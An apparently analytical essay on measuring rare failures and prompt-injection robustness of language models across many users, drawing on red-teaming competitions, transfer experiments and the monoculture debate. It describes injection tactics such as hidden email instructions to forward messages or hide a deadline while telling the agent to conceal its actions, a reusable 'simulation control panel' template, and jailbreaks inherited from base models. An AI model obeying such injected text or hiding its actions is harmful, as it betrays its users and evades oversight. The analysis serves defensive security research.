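An exact sentence is a poor proxy for harmful responses in general, because a model can give the same information in many different words. Sampling whole responses solves this but needs many samples when failures are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

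To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by changing its internal activity as it wrote. They sampled from the unsafe version and gave each harmful response the weight

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version.

If the unsafe version writes a particular harmful response one time in a hundred and the original one time in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. The average of these weights, counting harmless responses as 0, estimates the original model's elicitation probability. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals.

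Rewording a request could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimate from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst-query risk among the other 70%. This was an easy test, since the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first and mostly contained other rewordings of the same requests.

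*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows a method from electronics testing that runs the same prompts many times, at settings that make responses more or less random, and estimates the chance of failure per run. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures in a million similar runs. Models with similar scores after three runs per prompt could have very different failure rates under repeated testing. Broadwater warns that repeated responses may not be fully independent, which would make the estimates less certain than they appear. The main comparison used about 90 prompts, so it measures how often models fail on those prompts and can't reveal a failure that only some other prompt would trigger.

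### When deployment contains something new

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't change their queries in response to what the model does. Because the line depends on only ten scores, an unusual test set can also change it a lot. Their largest deployments had at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million. They suggest updating the forecast as deployment queries arrive, which would help if usage changes gradually.

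Even when the distribution stays the same, a test can miss a rare type of query. If one query in 10,000 is of a particularly dangerous type, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about a hundred. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores come only from ordinary queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the highest probability among 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250 others.

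They traced the forecast's errors to three causes. When the forecast uses the ten highest test scores, chance variation in those scores usually makes it too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. A bend in the line can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test omits a dangerous type of query, the forecast is too low, and a better formula can't correct this if ordinary queries carry little information about the dangerous ones.

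Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed training the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal them. But without a safeguard against raising the risk, the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%, because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking models trained this way with measurements not used in training. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters.

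Any estimate of a rare failure's probability depends on where the queries come from. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models write extremely long or repetitive responses. Their method finds a level of severity that a fixed share of prompts exceeds, varies those prompts to find a higher level, and repeats. If each level keeps 10% of the prompts, four levels reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. The method worked with as few as 200 queries and needed no access to the model's internals. However, the prompts were random strings built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed when Eshra and colleagues used a different model to build the strings. They say their figures allow models to be compared under the same conditions but don't estimate how often these failures happen in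 real use.

### Random queries and chosen queries

A cryptographic bound covers every attacker within a given budget, while a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues applies to queries drawn at random from one distribution.

For an attacker who searches for random keys, this difference hardly matters, because no guess is better than another. Queries to a chatbot vary much more in their chance of success. In the example with the straight line, one query in 100,000 works at least 10% of the time. An attacker sending random queries needs about 100,000 to come across one like that, but someone who has found it on a forum, or by experimenting on a similar model, needs only about ten attempts to make it work. If many users copy it, the deployment no longer resembles the test, and failures that the forecast treated as independent happen together.

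When their assumptions hold, a valid bound can err only by being too cautious, but a forecast can still be too low because it estimates a random quantity from a small sample. A developer could multiply the forecast by a safety margin. A margin of ten would have covered at least 72% of cases in the misuse experiments, but cryptographers plan for attacks that succeed less than once in a trillion tries.

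Testers can also search directly for the worst query, as an attacker would. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find queries too unusual for any ordinary user to send, and may miss dangerous ones because it covers the wrong queries.

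## One attack against many users and many models

A forecast that treats failures as independent can be badly wrong for a chatbot. In a multi-user bound, each user of a cipher holds an independent random key, and breaking one key does not help break the others. But everyone who uses the same chatbot relies on the same weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its responses, so an attack that works on one user may work on all of them.

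Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and it can compromise every AI agent that summarises it.

*Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) defines a class break as a vulnerability that breaks a whole class of systems at once, such as every computer running a particular operating system. One skilled person works out the attack and can then write software that repeats it.

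The nearest equivalent in cryptography to serving one model to many users is a manufacturer putting the same key in a million devices. An attacker can also open an account with a chatbot and practise in private on the same model that the victims use, whereas practising on one's own random key does not help to break anyone else's.

### A thousand users and one expected victim

Suppose 1,000 people each have an AI assistant that reads their email, and a malicious email has a 0.1% chance of working on any one assistant. If the attacker sends it to all 1,000 people, the expected number of victims is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whether or not the failures are independent.

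If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one victim is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and the chance of more than five is below 0.1%. If they are perfectly correlated, the email has a 0.1% chance of working on all 1,000 users and a 99.9% chance of working on none.

Real deployments fall between these extremes. Suppose one malicious email in a hundred exploits a weakness and works on each user 10% of the time, while the other 99 never work. The expected number of victims is still 1.

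| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one victim | Average number of victims, if there are any | Chance of at least 50 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1.6 | practically zero |
| One email in 100 works on 10% of users | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

In the middle row, the correlation between any two users' outcomes is only about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts N correlated users into an equivalent number of independent ones:

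effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)·ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. With 1,000 users and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 10. The users behave roughly like ten independent groups of a hundred, each of which tends to fall together.

Correlation makes any one email less likely to compromise at least one user, but it greatly helps an attacker who can try many emails. If failures are perfectly correlated, the attacker can test drafts on their own account until one works, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Sending that draft to 1,000 people takes another 1,000 emails, so compromising all of them takes about twice as much work as compromising one. If failures are independent, a draft that worked on the attacker's account is no more likely than any other to work on someone else's, so compromising 1,000 people takes about a million emails. The scaling factor that Auerbach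 and colleagues defined for keys is therefore about 2 when failures are perfectly correlated and 1,000 when they are independent.

The developer also benefits from a shared model, because one change to it can protect every user. But somebody has to notice the attack first, and a well-written injection also includes an instruction to the agent not to mention what it has done.

### Why users of the same model can differ

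Two users with the same model and the same email may still get different results because models choose their words partly at random. This randomness provides less independence than one might expect. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model answered 50 forecasting questions in separate runs. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model. By the formula above, ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. However, those copies all answered the same questions, whereas each user's assistant handles a different inbox.

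The user's context also matters, because an injected instruction may name a tool that one agent has and another lacks, or may fit one user's task and look out of place in another's. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments with attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, all in ten of the environments. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the successes would have been spread across about 26 environments. The attacks also varied between environments, so this test can't separate the effect of context from the effect of attack strength.

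Even customers who choose the same product don't always get the same weights, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers some requests in place of Fable 5.1. In the coding test with the stronger version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack, so the published success rate of 56.87% is an average of nearly 90% on Opus 4.8 and zero on Fable 5.1. In the browser test, about 17% of attempts succeeded when Opus 4.8 answered, compared with fewer than 1% when Fable 5.1 did.

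Permissions also limit how far an attack can spread. An agent that can read mail but not send it can't forward a month of messages, whatever it reads. Anthropic's auto mode combines its probes for injected instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, no attack in the 110 browser environments succeeded against Fable 5.1, and one succeeded against its predecessor, Fable 5. Anthropic points out that an attack has to get past both layers. But the layers are the same for every user, so an attacker who found a way past both could use it widely.

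### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one of Gray Swan's competitions, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built from 22 models. The 44 scenarios included getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records and getting a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a 14-year-old. Participants broke every model in every scenario. Instructions hidden in outside material worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation.

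*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition devoted to hidden instructions, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Most attacks had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email contained instructions for an agent to mark a message about an important deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

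Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attacks on it succeeded, but participants still broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, at a rate of 8.5%. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario in which they were tested.

If the 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 had been spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, and each had a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 scenarios. They broke only 13, so the model's weaknesses were concentrated in particular scenarios. The 0.5% average therefore understates the danger for users whose work resembles one of those 13, and may overstate it for users whose work resembles one of the other 24.

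Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks that inject a single message into the conversation. But they consider even low success rates a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside documents a day.

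### Which attacks work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues then tested whether attacks transfer between models. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on all 13 models and two others. The table gives the share that worked, grouped by the model each attack had originally succeeded against.

| Model that the attacks first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
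|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

An attack that beat the most robust model usually had a good chance against any other, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. In the 2025 competition, the pattern was similar, and models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to have the same weaknesses.

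Part of this pattern arises simply because weak models are vulnerable to many attacks. Of all the attacks in the collection, 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL, so a high success rate against that model isn't remarkable. Gemini 3 Pro provides a better test. Only 16% of the whole collection succeeded against it, but at least 44% of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 did. Those attacks seem to exploit something that many models have in common.

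But there were only 44 of them, and they weren't a random sample. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that someone who succeeded on one model could adapt the attack for others, which would make attacks appear to transfer more than they naturally do. If someone refined an attack on several weaker models before trying it on Opus 4.5, it would almost certainly work on those models too. The researchers also ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed when repeated on a model they had already beaten.

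Selection also affects the benchmark that Gray Swan builds from these competitions. Gray Swan chose the benchmark's latest attacks because they transferred well. Models that participants had targeted usually do worse on the benchmark because many of the attacks were written against them, so Anthropic now reports results only for models that weren't in the competitions. Those results measure how well a model resists attacks developed on other models. An attacker who can practise on the model itself may succeed more often.

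Finding a widely useful attack takes more effort. In the competition, about one in 200 attempts succeeded on Opus 4.5, compared with about one in 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who wants to reach users of many models may find the extra attempts worthwhile, but one whose victims all use the same weak model has no reason to make them.

### One template for 21 scenarios

Some attacks also worked in many scenarios with only small changes. Dziemian and colleagues searched for successful attacks with nearly the same wording and found a group of 63, all from one participant. These attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios (including the pilot round) and against nine models. They shared a template with text saying that the agent was inside a simulation and a fake control panel, so that the agent would treat the injected text as instructions from whoever ran the simulation.

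The 63 attacks can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of nine models and 21 scenarios, so the template didn't necessarily work on every model in every scenario. It still saved its author most of the work of inventing a new attack each time. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates like this one.

The 2025 competition produced a template that was even easier to reuse. It had a blank for the harmful task, which anyone could fill in with a plain request. The same template worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

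These templates resemble universal perturbations of images, but the certificates for such perturbations don't apply to templates, because an attacker can adjust the wording for each victim.

### Any one model, or everyone's model

When several models are available, how their differences affect an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants help with a harmful project needs only one capable model to comply, while someone who wants to compromise as many people as possible has to attack whichever models the victims use.

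Suppose there are five equally popular models, and a given jailbreak or injection has a 10% chance of working on each.

| How the models' weaknesses are related | Chance that at least one model yields | Chance that all five yield |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

Variety among models therefore helps a person seeking a harmful answer, who has five different chances of getting it, but it protects the users of the five assistants, because a single attack is very unlikely to reach them all. An attack reaches 10% of users on average in both rows.

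Making one model safer does little to stop a misuser who can switch to another. If the attack's chance of working on one of the five independent models drops from 10% to 1%, the chance that it works on at least one of the five only drops from 41% to 35%. The same improvement cuts the risk to that model's own users by 90%.

A misuser needs a model that complies with the request and is capable enough to help. If the most capable models were always the hardest to attack, the misuser would have to trade capability for compliance, but the 2026 competition offers little evidence of this. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found only a weak relationship that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, but attacks worked 8.5% of the time on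 Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

That competition tested hidden instructions, not requests from misusers, so it doesn't measure how easily someone could get a harmful answer from these models. The direct attacks in the 2025 competition come closer to measuring that. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 22 models in every scenario, so a patient enough misuser might not have needed to switch models.

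When users are spread over several models, the number that one attack can reach depends largely on how often attacks transfer. If attacks never transferred, an attack on one of five equally popular models could reach at most a fifth of the users. At the transfer rates of the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, an attack that had beaten that model would have at least a 44% chance of working on each of the other four. Robustness also still varied widely between developers in September 2026, when the benchmark attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time on Fable 5.1 and between 24% and 53% of the time on most models from other developers. Spreading users across models could therefore move some of them to a less robust model.

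### Monoculture in software

Security researchers had a similar debate about Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that it was dangerous for nearly all personal computers to run the same operating system. They called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. Geer and colleagues wrote that the worms Nimda and Slammer spread so quickly because an attacker hardly had to guess what software the next computer was running.

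Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects against random faults, since two machines rarely break down at the same moment, but not against an attack that can reach both machines if they have the same flaw. Similarly, a second copy of a model checking the first catches some of its random mistakes, but an injection that fools one copy will probably fool the other. Jasser and Garibay (2021), in *Resilience from Diversity*, proposed using diversity as a defence by answering each query with one of ten purposely different image classifiers, chosen at random.

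The controversial 2003 report came from an industry association that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case against the company. Schneier, who co-wrote the report, recalls in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that the security expert Marcus Ranum dismissed its argument. Schneier still thought monoculture was dangerous but considered it more important to protect the systems already in use. A practical objection to relying on diversity is that programs written separately can fail on the same inputs, because programmers tend to overlook the same situations.

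Depending on a single system can cause harm even when nobody attacks it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining applicant on its list.

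If both firms rank applicants with the same algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it had made its own ranking, it might have noticed someone the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which using the algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does, but both firms end up with worse employees on average than if they had ranked the applicants independently.

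The size of this loss depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds it in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there. Neither result covers attackers. In hiring, a shared mistake matters in proportion to how often it occurs, so a rare one hardly affects the average, but an attacker can look for that rare mistake and exploit it repeatedly.

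### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Choosing models from different companies reduces risk only if the models fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

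Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company had publicly described a connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which uses a measure that corrects for differences in accuracy, also reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

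Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than from how the models were built. A good exam question has a tempting wrong answer that would attract people as well as models, so random choice is a low baseline for comparison. Forecasting studies have a similar problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1, however differently they reasoned, because their errors would be identical. Some of the events may also have been in the models' training data.

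Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market to study the practical effect of correlation. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of the applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Many of these applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference. But an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on the next firm's model to rate them higher.

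*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that the number of providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is. It recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and checking whether that predicts the failures that matter. For security, those failures are successful attacks, so the transfer experiments are more direct evidence than exam questions, despite the way participants chose their targets.

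### Weaknesses inherited from a base model

Models with different names may also come from the same original model. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many companies start with a publicly released one and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Each company can keep its fine-tuned model's new weights secret.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether this secrecy protects the company's model. They assumed the attacker has a copy of the public model but can't query the fine-tuned version. They wrote jailbreaks using several public models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each model. The jailbreaks worked much better on versions of the model they were written for than on versions of other models. Fine-tuning had left many of the original weaknesses in place.

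In this respect, a public model resembles a shared prime number in encryption. An attacker can study it undetected for as long as they like and use the results against every product built on it, including ones not yet in use. Unlike work on a prime, this work doesn't guarantee success against any particular product. Tan and colleagues also found a way to make these jailbreaks transfer less without making the fine-tuned model less useful.

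## The case for and against stating robustness per population

An attacker can start with the weakest of many targets, and an attack on one model can reach many of its users. These may be reasons for developers to state robustness for a population.

1. Attackers can often choose among targets, or use the same attack on many of them.
2. Many attackers gain from any success, or from a share of successes.
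3. A per-input or per-attempt rate doesn't determine how often those attackers get what they want.
4. A robustness claim should therefore name the population it covers.

### Do attackers choose targets and reuse attacks?

A change that gets one malicious file past a malware detector can be reused on others. *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018) describes a program that made random changes to 500 malicious PDF files until a detector accepted them as harmless. The program opened each altered file in a virtual machine to check that it still did its damage. Some files needed a complicated series of changes, but inserting one element worked on 162 of the 500.

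Evans also measured how much an attacker gains by choosing among images. With a copy of a CIFAR-10 model, the attack needed 82 steps for the average image and 3.6 for the twenty easiest. To get twenty successes, attacking images in random order took about 20 times as many steps as the best possible order, while a simple ranking took 1.2 times as many. Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives two conditions for this kind of attack to be worthwhile: the effort required has to vary widely between inputs, and the attacker has to be able to predict which inputs will be easy. Both conditions held for the robust CIFAR-10 model that Suya and colleagues attacked.

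Some attackers cannot choose their target. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get it past a copyright filter. An easier video would be useless, because the viewers want to see that match. But the attacker can crop the picture or film a television screen, since the viewers will put up with it. A test that allows only tiny changes to a randomly drawn video would therefore model the target roughly correctly but greatly underestimate how much the attacker can change the video.

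Real attackers may also be less sophisticated than researchers assume. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics. These are usually easy to repeat, which supports the premise about reuse. But they also make robust accuracy under a gradient attack a poor guide to what most attackers will do.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, explains why internet criminals need either attacks they can reuse or a good way of choosing victims. Herley counts two billion internet users, so even if there were two million attackers, there would be a thousand users for each one, and most users can't be facing a determined attacker of their own. An attacker who wants money also has to earn more on average than the attacks cost, including the failed attacks and the work of finding victims.

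Herley calls an attack scalable if attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Mass phishing and worms are scalable. Guessing a password from the name of somebody's dog isn't, because the attacker has to research each victim.

An attacker who can't scale has to find the few people worth attacking. If a share d of the population is worth attacking and a share T of the attacks must pay off, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about T/d times as common among people worth attacking as among everyone else. When one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, the sign has to be 500 times as common. For comparison, Herley notes that a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. Most people worth attacking therefore escape because attackers can't identify them.

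Herley concludes that only a minority of attack types scale. That minority has probably grown since, because a language model can write a different message for each victim. Prompt injection reduces the attacker's work further, since an instruction to forward every message about unpaid invoices makes the victim's own assistant find the relevant information. The premise that attackers choose targets or reuse attacks therefore seems more likely to hold for AI assistants than for the attacks Herley studied.

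### Who gains from any success?

An attacker who wants to get into a company's network may need only one employee's account. Most financial criminals need many accounts, because each one is worth very little. Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 for access to a thousand infected computers, or 10 to 18 cents each. A network of infected computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Stolen bank passwords are hard to turn into cash because banks can reverse most transfers. So thieves recruit people to receive the money and send it on by a method that can't be reversed, and each recruit is useful only once or twice.

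*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim can compete with mass attacks only if a few users have very high value, most have little, and the attacker can see which are which. Such an attacker gains almost nothing by breaking into a random account.

The premise about gains is therefore true of much cybercrime, but it leaves out stalkers, many spies and others who target a particular victim. The premise also implies that counting broken accounts can mislead, because a thousand assistants with no access to anything valuable may be worth less to a thief than one that can approve payments.

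### What a rate leaves open

The three imaginary models that each had a single-attempt attack success rate of 1% show that this rate doesn't determine the chance of at least one success. But the rate seems to be enough for a mass attacker, who cares about average profit. The average number of victims is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, however the successes are distributed.

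An average success rate is enough if attackers must choose attacks at random, but not if they can test them first. Suppose one in a hundred malicious emails works on 10% of users and the rest never work, for an average success rate of 0.1%. If each email costs one cent to send and each victim brings in $5, a random email brings in half a cent on average and loses money. An attacker who first tests drafts on their own account will need about a thousand attempts, costing $10, to find one that works. Each further copy of that draft then brings in 50 cents on average. If every email instead worked on 0.1% of users, the published rate would be the same, but testing wouldn't help and the attack would lose money.

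The conclusion that robustness should be stated per population follows for attackers who can choose their targets or attacks. It doesn't follow that such a statement is always possible or worth the effort, and most objections concern either whether it is possible or whether it is worthwhile.

### When multiplying gives an empty bound

A multi-user bound in cryptography can remain useful despite a large loss factor because the single-user attack probability it multiplies is tiny. Carlini (2019), crediting Evans, compares the standards of different fields in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*. Cryptographers design for an attack success probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ and call a system broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. In computer systems security, the corresponding figures are 2⁻³² and 2⁻²⁰. In machine learning, they are 2⁻¹ and 2⁰, so a defence may fail half the time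 and counts as broken only when the attack always works.

The best AI agents now do far better than that on a single attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, failed on about 0.07% of attempts in the prompt-injection benchmark. The table multiplies each starting figure by the number of targets, which gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one is compromised.

| Chance of breaking one target | 1,000 targets | 1 million targets | 1 billion targets |
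|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹²⁸ (cryptography) | 2⁻¹¹⁸ | 2⁻¹⁰⁸ | 2⁻⁹⁸ |
| 2⁻³² (computer systems) | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 4,000 | 25% |
| 0.07% (a robust AI agent) | 70% | no limit | no limit |
| 50% (an image classifier in 2019) | no limit | no limit | no limit |

A probability bound above 100% is uninformative, so critics can fairly ask what including the number of users adds. One answer is that the danger is often real. If each of a million attempts independently has a 0.07% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and a developer who publishes only the 0.07% figure does not disclose this.

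A better answer is to limit the chance that an attack breaks a large share of users. Suppose an attack succeeds against a share p of users on average. The chance that it breaks a share s or more of them is at most p/s, because otherwise the average would be higher than p. If p is 0.07%, an attack drawn from the tested kind has at most a 7% chance of breaking 1% of users, and at most a 0.7% chance of breaking 10%. These limits are the same for a thousand users or a billion. They do grow in proportion to the number of attacks tried, so 100 attacks raise the 0.7% to 70%. Even so, a developer can give a useful limit for large breaches when a limit on the chance of at least one victim would be uninformative.

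### When nobody knows how failures are related

Attacks on users of the same model don't succeed independently, and a single-user rate doesn't show how correlated the successes are. If an email attack has a 0.07% chance of succeeding against each of 1,000 users, the chance that it succeeds against at least one of them could be anywhere from 0.07% to 70%.

The limit of p/s holds however failures are related, but it is often much too cautious. To get a tighter limit, a tester has to send the same attack to many simulated users, count how many it succeeds against, and repeat this with other attacks. Testing 100 emails on 1,000 users takes 100,000 runs but provides only 100 observations of how many users an email succeeds against. If none of the 100 succeeds against a large share of users, up to 3% of such emails could still do so, by the rule of three.

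This objection is a good reason to distrust population figures calculated from a single-user rate and an assumed correlation. It is a weaker reason to omit them, because reporting only a single-user rate leaves the same uncertainty in place without disclosing it.

### Choosing a population that flatters

A developer could make its assistants look safer by counting more harmless targets. If an attack breaks half of the 10,000 assistants that are allowed to send email and none of the 990,000 that can only read it, the developer could report that the attack breaks 50% of the assistants that can send email, or 0.5% of all assistants.

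The usual rates have the same weakness. In the tests by Maple and colleagues, 15 of the 36 versions of the code-based attack on Mistral-7B failed on every request. A developer who happened to test one of those could have reported a perfect score. Maple and colleagues propose publishing a number for how unusual the best version is:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − average ASR) ÷ best ASR.

It is 0 if every version works equally well and close to 1 if only one works. For this attack it was 0.80, so the best version did about five times as well as the average one.

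Naming the population lets readers see which one the developer chose, though the developer can still choose a convenient one. A buyer who reads "all registered accounts, including read-only ones" can ask for the figure without the read-only accounts. A standard set of populations, such as assistants that can send mail or make payments, would leave developers less room to choose. An outside tester could also choose the population.

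### Patches and bans

A cryptographic game has fixed rules, whereas a chatbot's operator can change the model's safeguards during an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic released the model on June 9 and by June 30 had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. An estimate based on attackers using that technique on every user for a year would have been far too pessimistic.

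Mass attacks are also easier to notice. Herley notes that an attack that reaches millions of people alerts defenders and rival criminals. In Gilmer and colleagues' framework, a defender who sees the attack first can train on samples of it, which gives the defender a large advantage unless the attacker then adapts.

How much this helps depends on speed. An attacker who sends a million emails in ten minutes may be finished before anyone reports the first one. Anthropic's patch took up to three weeks, and for most of that time nobody could use the model, because Anthropic had suspended access after a US government order. The 99% figure covers one specific technique, not new variants of it. If a model's weights are public, the developer may be unable to respond at all, because it can't change copies that other people run.

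A robustness statement can account for these differences by counting only what an attacker can do before the defender responds, and by giving the response time the developer has achieved in drills. A shorter response time then improves the figure, as it should.

### When the attacker wants one person

A journalist whose enemies want to read their mail needs a limit on the chance that their own assistant fails after many attempts. A statement about 1% of all users doesn't help them because it doesn't provide that limit.

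In cryptography, a multi-user bound also limits the risk to each particular user. If the chance that at least one of a billion keys is broken is below 2⁻⁵⁰, then the chance that a particular key is broken is also below 2⁻⁵⁰. For chatbots, the chance that an attack succeeds against at least one user is often close to 100%, so it doesn't usefully limit the risk to a particular user, such as a journalist.

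The journalist can't rely on the usual averages either, because their inbox may be one of the weak ones. A certificate can guarantee robustness for a single image, but nothing similar exists for an assistant that reads email. The best available substitute is to test each type of user separately, with as many attempts as a determined attacker would make, and publish the result for the weakest type. This objection applies to any single-number statement, and a population statement should include the result for the weakest target along with the total.

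### The case for per-input measures

Per-input measures are easier to estimate precisely and to compare than population measures. A tester with 10,000 images can measure a robust accuracy of 70% with a standard error of less than half a percentage point, and laboratories that use the same images and attacks can compare their results directly. A population measure such as the effort needed to break the easiest 1% of images would depend on only a hundred of them, and a slightly different attack could change which hundred.

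They are also what developers need for training. As Evans explains in the 2019 course, adversarial training looks for weights that minimise

average over training inputs of (largest loss that any allowed change to the input can cause).

Because the training objective is an average over inputs, each training step can use a small batch, and every input helps improve the model. If the objective were to protect the weakest of a million inputs, most batches wouldn't contain that input and would do little to improve the model.

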